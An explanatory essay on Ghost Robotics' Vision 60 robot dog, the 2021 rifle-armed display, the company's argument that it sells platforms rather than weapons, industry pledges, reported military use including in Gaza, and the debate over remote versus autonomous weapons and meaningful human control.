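# Ghost Robotics and the debate over armed robot dogs

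## The robot dog with a rifle and the reaction to it

Ghost Robotics, a company in Philadelphia, makes a four-legged robot called the Vision 60 and sells it mainly to armed forces. Engineers call this type of machine a quadruped robot, but most people call it a robot dog. In October 2021 the company showed a Vision 60 with a rifle on its back at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, a trade exhibition in Washington. The image became a symbol in the debate over autonomous weapons, although a person had to aim and fire the rifle.

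SWORD, a specialist rifle maker in Nevada, made the gun and named it the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle, or SPUR. The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* reported that this was apparently the first Ghost Robotics machine to carry an actual weapon. SPUR fires the 6.5 mm Creedmoor, which Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* described as a cartridge that began in long-range target shooting and was later taken up by US special operations snipers. SWORD Defense (2021) claimed precision fire at up to 1,200 metres but gave no test results. The same figure appeared on a product card circulated at the exhibition, but Ghost Robotics later told The War Zone that it had not supplied the card. SlashGear's *Robotic Dogs Get Their Own Remote-Controlled Night Vision Sniper Rifle* listed a ten-round magazine, a thermal camera and a 30-times optical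 zoom. QinetiQ (2022), a British defence company, gave the weight as 7.7 kg.

A trained service member at a ground control station can load, clear and fire the gun, and make it safe, over an encrypted wireless link. SWORD Defense wrote that SPUR can do none of this without a human in the loop. Ghost Robotics told Popular Science on 19 October 2021 that a person had to operate the robot as well as the weapon, and that the robot was autonomous only in avoiding obstacles and walking between set points.

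Both companies openly promoted the armed robot. Ghost Robotics' display in Washington listed "lethality" among the robot's uses, along with base patrol and bomb disposal. The company announced its "latest lethality" on Twitter, and SWORD called the robot "Warfighters best friend" on Instagram, as Panorama.am reported in *Robot dog armed with sniper rifle unveiled in US* (2021).

### The company and the Vision 60

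Ghost Robotics' founders, Avik De and Gavin Kenneally, met as doctoral students in the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. They studied under Daniel Koditschek, an authority on legged robots, and formally launched the company with Jiren Parikh in 2015, according to its own history. Parikh was chief executive at the time of the 2021 display, and Kenneally holds the post now. In a 2021 open letter, Koditschek demanded that the company stop using his laboratory's name, though he has since softened towards the company.

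Ghost Robotics has had military buyers from the start. Its first contract came from the Naval Special Warfare Command, as 34th Street Magazine reported in *In the GRASP of Death* (2026), and by 2020 its robots were patrolling Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. In March 2023 the company was settling terms to supply six robots to Japan's ground and air forces for guard duty and reconnaissance, according to Janes (2023), a defence publication. Ghost Robotics said it had shipped more than 450 robots as of October 2024. By April 2026 the company's *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential* put the total above 1,000 and the number of national security customers above 25. These figures cover the robot in all its forms and don't show how many carry guns. The sales also don't amount to wholesale adoption. Kenneally told Janes in December 2025 that the US military still had no formal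 requirement for robots of this kind, even though the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force were all customers.

The South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 has owned most of Ghost Robotics since July 2024, when it bought 60% of the company for $240 million, at a valuation of $400 million (Ghost Robotics, 2024). A Korean private equity firm joined in the purchase, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LIG Nex1 Completes Acquisition of US Ghost Robotics*. The US government committee that reviews foreign investment approved the deal, according to Daum's *LIG Nex1 acquires 60% stake in Ghost Robotics* (2024). LIG Nex1 renamed itself LIG Defense & Aerospace in March 2026 (The Korea Times, *LIG Nex1 rebrands as LIG Defense & Aerospace to bolster global ambitions*, 2026). It also has armed ground robots of its own, including a three-tonne tracked vehicle with a Gatling gun and an anti-tank missile that it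 showed in Seoul in October 2025 (Sengupta and Nair, *ADEX 2025*).

In July 2026, Ghost Robotics wrote in *Versatility in Motion* that the Vision 60 weighs 51 kg, stands 68.5 cm tall, is 95 cm long and can walk continuously for about three hours on one battery. The journalist Don Steinberg put its price at around $160,000 in *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (September 2026). The company advertised a top speed of 3 metres per second in *Vision 60 statistics* in March 2025, but by July 2026 it was quoting 2.4 and said it was working towards 3.

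The robot itself is the platform, and anything a customer or partner mounts on it, such as a camera, mechanical arm, chemical sensor or gun, is a payload. The robot can carry 10 kg, the same figure Janes gave in 2023. If the limit was also 10 kg in 2021, SPUR took up about three-quarters of it, leaving little capacity for other equipment. Ghost Robotics' current product page does not list a gun among the payloads.

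### Remote operation and autonomy

Much of the later dispute is about definitions, and the 2021 robot, SPUR, illustrates each one. A remotely operated weapon is one that a person aims and fires from a distance, and SPUR fit that definition as both companies described it.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The robot in Washington would have been one if software had picked a person out of the camera image and fired without an operator deciding to. The Vision 60's ability to walk a set route by itself did not count towards this, because the definition concerns the choice of target and the attack. Autonomous and operator-controlled weapons can still share most of their parts. The War Zone pointed out that gunsights able to detect a target and lock on to it were already on the open market in 2021, but that neither company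 had said it was working on one for SPUR.

Campaigners for a treaty, including Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups publicly launched in 2013, want weapons to be under meaningful human control. This standard requires people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Having a remote operator pull the trigger is not enough to meet it. For example, an operator who fired the robot dog's SPUR rifle at a figure on a screen, with too little information to tell who it was, would not have meaningful control by the campaigners' standard.

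### Why this robot caused alarm

The US Army had already tested an armed ground robot in the mid-2000s, a small tracked machine called SWORDS (the name is unrelated to the Nevada company). *Weaponized Talon*, a brochure from its maker, Foster-Miller, lists an M16 rifle, a choice of machine guns or a .50-calibre Barrett rifle, with alternative mounts for a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. An operator controlled the robot by radio or fibre-optic cable from a briefcase-sized unit. SWORDS could carry heavier weapons than SPUR under the same sort of control, so neither the gun nor the remote link can explain the stir in 2021.

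Legs are the obvious difference. Parikh thought that legged machines stir "evolutionary memories of predators". The writer Sam Baron (2021), in *Gun-toting robo-dogs look like a dystopian nightmare*, argued instead that people react to the likeness to a dog in particular. He reasoned that because dogs are intelligent and make their own decisions, a gun in the shape of a dog looks like a gun that decides for itself, even when a person steers it throughout. He recalled that in 2015, when the robot maker Boston Dynamics posted footage of technicians kicking a doglike robot to demonstrate its balance, many viewers felt sorry for the robot and called the kicking wrong.

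Neither man offered a test of his explanation, and both could be partly right. The company did not set out to build a dog. Kenneally told Steinberg that the shape was the most efficient way to pack the components together. Parikh said that the company avoided the term "robot dogs" where it could, according to the Digital Trends article *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots*.

People also have a more practical reason for unease, because the Vision 60's legs let it climb stairs and move through houses into the places where people shelter. The War Zone listed access to tight spaces among the military attractions of arming it.

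Input called the armed robot a "demon beast" and the most dystopian yet in *How do you make a robot dog scarier?* The question of who controlled it took some days to settle. Popular Science first wrote that the degree of human control over movement, targeting and firing remained to be seen. It added the company's answer in an update, after the exhibition had closed and the photographs had spread widely.

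### What people already thought of robot dogs

By 2021 the public had been watching videos of robot dogs for more than a decade. Most of the videos came from Boston Dynamics, whose yellow robot Spot is the best-known robot dog. Two researchers used Twitter to study what people thought of these robots. They collected 117,215 tweets from May 2007 to August 2020 that mentioned Boston Dynamics together with either a word such as "dog" or "quadruped" or the name of one of its four-legged robots. They excluded retweets so that a few viral posts would not dominate the sample, and analysed the 88,970 tweets in English.

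The researchers counted tweets by month and scored each as positive, neutral or negative with VADER, a program that uses a list of words rated by people and rules for things like negation. They then examined how Twitter users had used the words that most influenced the scores, by lining up the occurrences of each word with the text on either side.

In the raw scores, positive tweets about the robots outnumbered negative ones in 103 of the 117 months scored. One exception was February 2018, the second-busiest month in the sample, when Boston Dynamics released a video of two Spot robots working together to get through a door. That month 35.5% of tweets were negative and 28.0% were positive. In April 2020, when the news was about Spot helping hospitals assess patients remotely during the pandemic, 55.8% were positive.

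After reading tweets themselves, the researchers concluded that VADER's scoring overstated positive feeling and understated negative feeling. Twitter users were often sarcastic, and VADER counted "Great, just great" as praise. Users also called the robots both adorable and terrifying, so the scores cancelled out. And they expressed dread by referring to fiction, which the program's word list did not cover. The tweets mentioned the British television series *Black Mirror* 1,041 times and named "Metalhead", its late 2017 episode in which robot dogs hunt down people, 330 times. They mentioned the *Terminator* films 400 times.

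That conclusion is persuasive about the direction of the error, but its size is unclear because the researchers did not rescore the tweets by hand. The references to fiction are also easy to overstate, since *Black Mirror* was named about once for every 85 English tweets. Some of the gloom was second-hand. Of 300 uses of the word "doomed", 154 were people sharing the same line from one technology article.

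The study is also limited as evidence about Ghost Robotics because it concerns another company's robots, none of them armed, and its data stop fourteen months before the rifle appeared. The researchers mention a strong negative response on Twitter to the 2021 display but did not measure it. Their data do show that people already feared killer robot dogs, and had been joking about them for years, when Ghost Robotics produced one with a gun. The association has lasted, and Steinberg was still referring to *Black Mirror* in September 2026. Ghost Robotics itself has complained, in *Robots in the Real World*, that books and films often cast robots as evil.

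### "Saving lives" and the uses of revulsion

The same researchers made a larger argument about how makers respond to this fear. They observed that Boston Dynamics moved its publicity away from soldiers and towards hospitals, building sites and collapsed buildings, and spoke of robots that save lives. Military planners had used the same language long before. In 1999 two authors with ties to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote that robots would save lives by taking over dangerous tasks and scouting ahead of troops. They added that robots would also save lives less directly, because a more effective force loses fewer of its own people. By that last reasoning, a robot that kills enemy soldiers also saves lives. The researchers concluded that the phrase lets goodwill earned in hospitals make military machines easier to accept, and weakens the pressure to regulate them.

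The 2021 display fits their account well. Nine days after unveiling the technology, SWORD headed its announcement by claiming that it was "proven" to increase the survival of US service members, but offered no proof. Parikh said that he would be proud if the robots had saved one life, and predicted that people would get used to them as they had to armed drones, saying "they just have to be socialized." But there is little evidence that such talk has the effect the researchers describe. Tweets were warmer in a month of hospital news, but this does not show that the warmth carried over to robots with guns, and the reaction in Washington suggests that little of it did. The researchers also accepted that robot dogs have real humanitarian uses. A robot that goes first through a door with a gunman behind it may well save the officer who would otherwise have gone, even if saying so is also good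 publicity. That does not settle whose lives the robot saves, or whether it needs a gun to do so.

Even if talk of saving lives makes armed robots easier to accept, their resemblance to dogs may make them harder to ignore. Baron saw some good in that. He noted that the armed Vision 60 is no more autonomous than most military drones, which people have learned to live with. If the dog makes people stop and think where the drone does not, their revulsion is useful. For him, the real danger of autonomous weapons is that citizens can easily distance themselves from killing done in their name. He proposed, half-seriously, that if armed robots are coming anyway, they should look like pets. People feel responsible for what their pets do, even though they regard the pet as choosing for itself, and he hoped they would feel some of the same responsibility for the robots. He made clear that he would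 rather nobody built them.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A shock that leads people to ask about drones is useful even if it rests on a mistake about who controls the robot, because they can correct the mistake as they learn more. The proposal about pets works only if people keep making that mistake and see the robot as a creature with a will of its own, when in 2021 an operator at a control station controlled the trigger. Owners feel responsible for a dog because it is theirs and lives with them, but a citizen looking at a photograph of an armed robot has no such tie and may just as easily blame the machine and forget the person who fired.

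## The company's case that it sells platforms, not weapons

Ghost Robotics agrees that people, not machines, are responsible for what an armed robot does, and in its view those people are its customers. Jiren Parikh, then chief executive, took this position after the 2021 display, saying that if customers needed to put a weapon on the robot to do their job, "we're happy for them to do that." He saw no difference between his company and any other that sells governments technology with both civilian and military uses, according to Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site.

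### The defence

The company's partners make the guns, and some of the demand for them comes from armies. Britain's defence ministry paid £449,000 for two Vision 60s, with a warranty, for what Scott (2022) identified as its Tactical Weaponised UGV (unmanned ground vehicle) project. A year later the US Army said it was exploring how to add an infantry rifle to the robot (Roaten, 2023). When the Army's 10th Mountain Division tried the Vision 60 with an M16 in August 2024, the mount came from a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, according to Jack Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding*. Poulson is a persistent critic of the company, but this detail supports its case that it sells platforms, not weapons.

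Ghost Robotics also restricted its sales, supplying "allies only", according to *Meet The Startup Behind The Robot ‘Dogs’*, Ben Franklin Technology Partners' summary of a February 2022 Forbes profile of Parikh. That November, Ghost Robotics (2022) named Britain, Australia, Israel, Germany, Singapore and the South Korean presidential office as users, alongside the US Army, Air Force and special forces.

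Parikh and his successor, Gavin Kenneally, justified arming the robot as a way to protect soldiers. Parikh said the aim was "to keep our people from getting hurt". In 2026 Kenneally told 34th Street Magazine that supporting government customers "may mean weaponized payloads on the robots" to keep troops out of harm's way. Janes reported that US Army officials want robots to make first contact with an enemy in many situations. An unarmed robot could do that by drawing fire or sending back pictures, but a gun would let its operator shoot back without sending a soldier forward.

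The most serious part of the defence is Ghost Robotics' argument, on its "Our Philosophy" page, that policy "should be determined by the elected government and not by individual companies." The company cited Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and the State Department's controls on which countries may buy advanced American technology. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government but not the directors of a robot company, and a supplier that could veto an army's equipment would be making defence policy without a mandate.

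The argument holds only if governments oversee what they buy and voters can find out about it. Parikh would not discuss many of the company's customers. 34th Street Magazine reported in 2026 that the Trump administration had cut almost 90% of the staff of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. When the buyer is an ally, the State Department can block the sale, but Directive 3000.09 does not bind the ally's army, and American voters do not elect its government.

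The company also promoted an armed robot itself. In 2020 Parikh told Digital Trends that killer robots were not on its road map and that "We've not heard once" of a government wanting to use the robot for weapons. The following year the company exhibited one with a rifle. A customer may have asked for it in the meantime, but if not, Ghost Robotics and SWORD were offering governments a weapon that none had requested. The company's announcement, reproduced by TechSpot, advertised the rifle among its "partner payloads" and tagged US Special Operations Command. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Robotic Rifle* described this version of SPUR as the product of the two firms' partnership.

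### The pledge Ghost Robotics did not sign

In October 2022 six robotics companies took the opposite position in an open letter: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree. In the full text, published in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, they promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look into technical features that might reduce the risk. They also urged all other robotics organisations not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the arming of such robots, a request that is hard to reconcile with Parikh's willingness to let customers mount what they needed.

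The signers added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Fortune (2022) took this to mean that they objected to private citizens and companies having armed robots, but not to states having them. However, the signers excluded only existing government technologies from their criticism, and their promise about their own robots contains no exception for government buyers.

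Amateurs had prompted the letter more than armies had. Contreras (2022), in *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*, reported that several social media videos showed people putting weapons on commercially available robots, including Boston Dynamics' Spot. A video released that July showed a Unitree robot firing a weapon, reportedly fitted by a Russian hoverbike maker. Military Times (2022) cited that video when it questioned how much the letter's phrase "when possible" would achieve.

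Ghost Robotics applauded the spirit of the letter but objected, correctly, that it never defined "general purpose". The signers said they were worried about robots "widely available to the public". If that is what the term means, the Vision 60 may fall outside the pledge, because it is expensive and sold mainly to armed forces. If the term means a robot that can do many jobs, the pledge covers the Vision 60, which carries a camera for one customer and a radiation sensor for another. The term needs a better definition, but Ghost Robotics dismissed the work of writing one as "splitting hairs".

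The word "support" in the letter is also unclear. In *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, one user of Open Robotics' forum accused Clearpath and Open Robotics of already supporting weapons work through hardware and software that armies also use. The letter gives no rule for deciding whether that accusation is right.

Campaigners found the pledge too weak for other reasons. Catherine Connolly wrote in Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* that it left the companies free to work with armies and police on other kinds of robots. She also pointed out that Hyundai Rotem, which is owned by Hyundai, as Boston Dynamics is, was developing a walking robot for counter-terrorism that combined "unmanned weapon systems" with autonomy, and had based a separate military robot on Spot. Connolly still welcomed the letter as a sign that industry was moving.

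Despite their public dispute, Stop Killer Robots and Ghost Robotics both doubt that companies' promises are enough, and both want governments to make the rules. They disagree about whether adequate rules already exist. Ghost Robotics cites a "longstanding and very considered" American record, while Stop Killer Robots wants new international law that would keep weapons under meaningful human control in every country.

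### Unitree's robots in Chinese exercises

Ghost Robotics' best evidence against the pledge is the military use of Unitree's robots. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reports that Chinese state television released a video on 25 May 2024 of a robot dog carrying and firing an automatic rifle during drills with Cambodia. Kharon, an investigative firm, identified the model as Unitree's B1. A Chinese soldier said the robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes". The US House of Representatives responded by adding a demand for a Pentagon threat assessment to its annual defence bill, and no member objected.

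In August 2025 Unitree replied that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun (2026) largely agreed in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*. By his account, the Chinese state gave Unitree tax breaks and official status, and universities with military ties bought its robots, so the state did not need to order the company to work with the army. One of those universities, North University of China, recorded in 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

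If Sun is right, the pledge failed because Unitree could not control its buyers, even if it kept its promise not to fit guns. US Marines also armed a Unitree robot in September 2023, when they attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 for remote firing.

Unitree's reply also closely resembles Ghost Robotics' defence, since both companies say they make the robot and others add the gun. But Unitree has little hope of tracking every robot it sells. Its Go2 costs $1,600, according to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), and the company sold more than 18,000 quadruped robots in 2025. Ghost Robotics has shipped only about 1,000 robots in total, mostly to military and government customers and each at roughly a hundred times the price of a Go2. It is much better placed to know what a buyer intends, and to refuse a sale or attach conditions. The pledge's failure at Unitree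 is therefore weak evidence that a similar promise would fail at Ghost Robotics.

In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies despite the firm's civilian status, and called it a contributor to China's defence industry, Martina reported.

### Koditschek's two judgements

Daniel Koditschek, whose University of Pennsylvania laboratory developed the basic technology behind the Vision 60, has been on both sides of this argument. In his open letter of November 2021, he objected to the company's "active partnership" in making an armed quadruped. He wrote that putting guns on small legged machines that would become agile and common "transgresses a crucial ethical barrier". He also warned that military technology often passes to police forces, and that the law may not adequately restrain how they use it.

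The longer passage in Action Network's *Petition to Shut Down Ghost Robotics* shows that his most quoted phrase, "weapons of mass destruction", referred to swarms of hundreds of armed robots coordinating autonomously, not to the robot in Washington. 34th Street Magazine wrote that he had applied the phrase to the company's robots.

By 2026 Koditschek was "quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position". He told 34th Street Magazine that the company could not direct what military laboratories did with its robots, any more than car makers could direct what those laboratories did with cars. He declined to judge arms manufacturers, just as he would not judge Ukrainians fighting for their liberty. But he said he was horrified by the use of robots in warfare, and thought that "the voice of democracy" would have to settle the matter. He had no answer when asked whether researchers should step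 in if the government refused to hold itself accountable.

The comparison with cars is fair for a robot that an army buys unarmed and later arms. But it does not address the 2021 letter, which condemned the company for helping to create an armed robot. The company also exhibited its robot with a gun mounted on it, which car makers do not usually do with their cars. His warning about police use is still valid because it did not depend on how much control the manufacturer had. He was also right that legged robots would become common. Unitree's founder cited a paper by Kenneally in his 2016 master's thesis, according to Martina, before turning robot dogs into a mass-market product.

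Koditschek has a stake in the debate, since about 85% of the research funding in his career has come from the Defense Department. He was already taking that money when he wrote the letter, so it cannot by itself explain the change.

### The concept video and the Rooster drone

About four months after its sale to the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 was announced, Ghost Robotics published a video of its robot killing people. Poulson described a Vision 60 quickly shooting two armed combatants with a SIG Sauer assault rifle. The rifle sat in a mount made by AimLock, a laser measured the distance to the targets, and an NVIDIA computer did the processing. The video resurfaced in May 2025, around the time of a special operations conference in Tampa that the company attended. Ghost Robotics did not respond to Poulson's repeated requests for comment.

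The video weakens Ghost Robotics' claim that it leaves the use of its robots to customers. By making a polished film of its robot shooting people, the company is recommending that use to buyers, even if a government takes the final decision. The video was a staged concept, though, so it is not evidence that the company has sold an armed robot or that anyone has used one in combat. The rifle and its mount carried other firms' names, which is consistent with the company's defence that it sells platforms, not weapons.

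The question is different for a second product, the Rooster, because Ghost Robotics did not design it. Made by the Israeli company RoboTiCan, the Rooster is a small drone in a wheeled cage that can roll through a building or tunnel and fly over obstacles. In The Droning Company's *Robotican Unveils Armed ROOSTER Configuration* (2025), RoboTiCan announced a version with a precision-guided warhead and software to detect, track and lock on to targets. Its chief executive, Hagai Balshai, said that forces could now carry out "surgical strikes inside structures". According to Poulson's *A Philadelphia company's obscured support for killing Palestinians with autonomous flying bombs*, Ghost Robotics began advertising itself as the drone's exclusive American reseller after this change.

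Ghost Robotics' sales page, *Cross-Breed Drone*, describes the Rooster as a reconnaissance drone for tunnels, ruins and disaster sites. It says the drone can carry up to 300 grams of "sensors and equipment" and doesn't mention a warhead. RoboTiCan gives the same 300-gram limit for the armed version, including the explosive. The page doesn't show that Ghost Robotics sells the armed version, and a drone that looks round a corner before a soldier does can protect that soldier. Even so, the company chose to stock the Rooster. It was already RoboTiCan's partner before the warhead was announced, but it promoted itself as the American reseller once RoboTiCan was openly marketing the drone as a weapon.

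### Gaza

The war in Gaza tested the company's defence, first on the question of who its customer was. *Israel recruits robot dogs for Gaza fighting*, published by Globes, reported that in December 2023 Brothers in Arms, an organisation of Israeli reservists, bought three Vision 60s for the army. *Gaza becomes Israel's testing ground for military robots* (Cohen, 2024) put the first batch at four, paid for by donors, and reported that the defence establishment later bought more. The company can still say that it supplies only allies, because the robots went to an allied state's army, but private donors rather than an elected government paid for the first ones. In February 2024, *Robotican to Distribute Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (Boguslavsky, 2024) reported that RoboTiCan had become the exclusive distributor of the Vision 60 in Israel.

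Reports of the robots' use there mostly describe reconnaissance. Cohen wrote that soldiers used them mainly to check buildings, open ground and tunnels for explosives and fighters before troops or army dogs went in. Some of the robots carried a Rooster, which could fly through a window or over an obstacle that stopped the larger machine. Several robots were damaged or destroyed, and each one lost may have spared a soldier or a dog, which is the protective role Parikh had promised. But the army found the robots heavy and expensive for tunnel work and preferred small drones, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Billy Penn.

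In December 2023, Israel's Channel 13 broadcast a segment that showed a Vision 60 firing a rifle. Poulson wrote that RoboTiCan, the robot's Israeli distributor, promoted the segment under a headline about an electric dog in the Hamas tunnels that could disarm explosives "and shoot". According to 34th Street Magazine, the segment showed robots firing "wildly into the distance". Neither account places the shooting in Gaza or describes a person as the target.

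No firm evidence has emerged that the Israeli army used armed Vision 60s in Gaza. Globes described the robots as unarmed in December 2023, and in April 2024 Billy Penn found no news reports of armed ones there. Stop Killer Robots, which had good reason to publicise such a case, wrote in *Use of robots for military purposes in Gaza* that the robots "do not appear to be weaponised". An anonymous post on an activist website claimed that robot dogs with machine guns had attacked Palestinians, but Poulson, who quoted the post, offered no evidence for the claim.

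Stop Killer Robots was concerned even about unarmed robots, because of how autonomous they were and because armies might later arm them. It argued that the use of robots in Gaza and Ukraine showed that self-regulation by companies would not protect civilians. Billy Penn reported that the robots there were apparently helping soldiers find militants and then capture or kill them. If soldiers act on what a robot's camera shows them, the robot can affect who gets shot nearly as much as a rifle does. Neither Ghost Robotics' distinction between platforms and weapons nor a pledge that forbids only guns has much bearing on that kind of involvement.

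### The protests in Philadelphia

The reports from Gaza made Ghost Robotics a target for protesters. In April 2024 marchers ended a demonstration outside its offices at Pennovation Works, a site owned by the University of Pennsylvania, and activists put up banners reading "Ghost Robotics fuels genocide". The company's spokesperson declined to comment on the protests. A group called Shut Down Ghost Robotics petitioned the university to cut all ties with the company and evict it.

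According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, the petition had more than 3,000 signatures by June 2024, when about a dozen people entered an engineering building to deliver it and university police cited six of them for trespassing. In July, some opponents spray-painted "MURDERER" on the front door of Kenneally's home. A later post on the activist website described a second attack in which they also smashed windows.

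On 22 January 2025 Ghost Robotics announced that it was leaving Pennovation Works for larger premises elsewhere in Philadelphia. Kenneally said the company needed room for its rapid growth and did not mention the protests. Poulson found that four months later the company had still not made the new address public and had restricted access to its X account. The company's sales make Kenneally's explanation believable, but its secrecy about the address suggests that the protests also had an effect.

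## Whether a remotely operated gun belongs in the autonomous weapons debate

Ghost Robotics leaves it to governments to decide how armies use its robots. Most of the rules governments have written or are discussing concern autonomous weapons, so they may not cover a rifle that a person aims and fires remotely. Experts disagreed about whether they did as soon as the armed Vision 60 appeared in October 2021.

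Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, told Futurism that the robot "crosses a moral, legal and technical line", and predicted that terrorists and rogue states would use such weapons. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has written extensively on autonomous weapons, attributed the furious replies on Twitter to ordinary people understanding "that allowing machines to decide to kill humans is a bad idea". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the robot resembled the armed drones that many armies already fly. He doubted that it raised any new ethical question, because humans controlled it and other countries had built remotely operated armed ground robots, but he said he would need to know more about the system to be sure.

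Horowitz was right about the robot as its makers described it. The US Army's SWORDS robot carried a gun under the same kind of remote control more than fifteen years earlier. Walsh accepted that the robot's degree of autonomy was unclear, and in the remarks Futurism printed he named no law that it broke. His warning about terrorists is stronger, but it doesn't depend on autonomy. For an attacker who wants to kill from a safe distance, a robot they steer is about as useful as one that picks its own victims, and Unitree's cheap robot dogs are already on sale.

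Russell's explanation of the anger is a guess. Some people may have mistakenly believed that the robot chose its own targets, while others may have known that a person controlled the gun and hated the robot anyway.

Horowitz commented on the robot dog as an academic, before he had a government policy to defend. He later joined the Pentagon, which assigned him to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. He explained the new version to reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

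### The steps of a shot

To fire a gun at someone, a person or machine has to move the gun into position, detect a possible target, track that target, aim and decide to fire. A designer can automate any of these steps and leave the others to a person, so calling a robot "autonomous" or "remotely operated" gives only a rough idea of what it does.

Software handled some of the 2021 robot's movement, but the two companies said people controlled everything that directly affected who would be shot.

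The US Army has given less detail about Lone Wolf, its own project to arm the Vision 60. In July 2023 Roaten saw the robot at a reception for lawmakers and spoke to Bhavanjot Singh, an Army manager who works on autonomy in armaments. The Army had already tried an M4A1 carbine on the robot and was considering the newer XM7 rifle. Singh called the robot a "battle buddy" for foot soldiers and said it could cross ground where wheeled vehicles might get stuck. The Army hoped to make it cheap enough to lose, so it could take risks in a soldier's place.

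In Roaten's account, Singh did not explain who or what would find the target, aim or fire. The Army was also fitting the robot with reconnaissance sensors. One sensor might send pictures to a soldier, while another might come with software that picks out people, and that difference matters a great deal once the same robot carries a rifle.

The make of a gun or its mount doesn't settle the question either. In the 10th Mountain Division's 2024 trial with an M16, any of the steps could have been automatic or manual. In Ghost Robotics' concept video, a computer probably did part of the aiming, using the laser's distance measurement to work out how high to point the barrel. It may also have detected and tracked the two men the robot shot. But the video was staged, so it is weak evidence of that and even weaker evidence of who would decide to fire in a real fight.

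### The argument from dignity and responsibility

Stop Killer Robots' main objection to autonomous weapons is their effect on the people they target. In a statement at the United Nations in New York, the campaign called such targeting an "extreme form of digital dehumanisation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), meaning that it reduces people to data and then uses the data to harm them. A sensor detects a shape, heat or a way of moving, and software matches it to a pattern. The campaign argues that machines cannot recognise people as human beings or understand what it means to end a life, and that killing someone in this way denies their dignity. It also warns that biased data would put people who already face discrimination at greater risk.

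The warning about bias would be weaker if software made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do, but the argument from dignity would be unaffected because it condemns even an accurate machine. Critics can reply that being recognised before being killed doesn't help the victim, and that an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't recognise anyone either. The campaign's view depends on believing that a human decision to kill matters in itself, regardless of how many people are killed or who they are. Even then, the argument gives no more reason to object to a remotely operated rifle than to any other rifle, provided the operator looks at a person and decides to shoot.

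The campaign also fears that nobody will be responsible. Jones, in *Digital Dehumanisation*, a 2021 essay for the campaign, warned that autonomous weapons would "remove or replace human involvement or responsibility". By contrast, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that responsibility always rests with the operator and the chain of command. That formally settles who takes the blame, but the army would then be blaming operators even for software errors they had no way of catching.

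Jones also warned of "creeping automation" that gradually takes over human decisions. Walsh raised a similar worry in 2021, saying that armies were already blurring the line between remote control and autonomous killing. He cited the assassination of an Iranian scientist in November 2020, in which Israeli operatives used an AI-assisted robot machine gun. For robot dogs, the fear is that a software change could turn a remotely operated gun into an autonomous weapon. If so, campaigners have good reason to care about guns that people still control.

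### How a remote gun could become autonomous

How much work it takes to make a remotely operated gun autonomous depends on the gun. SPUR already took wireless commands, which a computer can send as well as a person can, and its camera already supplied an image. Making the 2021 robot autonomous was possible but would have taken real engineering work. It would have needed software to find a person in the image and follow them, a way for the software to point the gun, and a program that fired without waiting for the operator. Some gunsights on sale at the time could already find and follow a person. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a fighter who is surrendering, is much harder, but an army willing to kill the wrong people could skip that step.

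A remotely operated gun is much closer to autonomy if it already detects, tracks and aims by itself. The operator's approval is then the only human step left, and a change of settings may be enough to remove it. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons could already act fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. An outside inspector would struggle to tell from the hardware whether an army required an operator's approval before such a gun fired.

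Armies would also have a practical reason to stop requiring the operator's approval. A robot dog is most useful inside buildings and tunnels, where it can easily lose its radio link, and a gun that needs approval cannot fire once the link drops. Designers can make the change harder, for example with a physical break in the firing circuit that only the operator's signal can close, but an army that owns the robot can rewire it.

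The campaign's fear is therefore better founded for guns with automatic tracking and aiming than it was for SPUR. This justifies checking a gun's software and requiring a new review whenever someone changes it, but not banning every remotely operated gun, since the same reasoning would count against many of the armed drones that armies already have.

### What a human approval is worth

Suppose the software on a robot dog draws a box around a figure on the operator's screen and prompts the operator to approve firing. The operator's approval is a useful check only if they have information the software lacks or can judge the same evidence better. An operator with two seconds and the same blurred thermal image will catch few of the software's mistakes. One who has watched the house for an hour, or can ask the soldiers outside who is in it, has a much better chance. These situations are very different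 by the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, even though a human approves the shot in both.

It also helps to know why the software chose that figure. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one expert said it is "almost impossible" to understand how AI planning tools reach a decision. An operator who can't understand the software's decision can check the figure on the screen but not the reasoning behind the choice. Bad information can also mislead a careful operator. Early in the war in Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that was marked as a military facility in reportedly outdated data, according to NOTUS. Whether or not AI helped choose the school, a person who approves a target because of a wrong label repeats the error.

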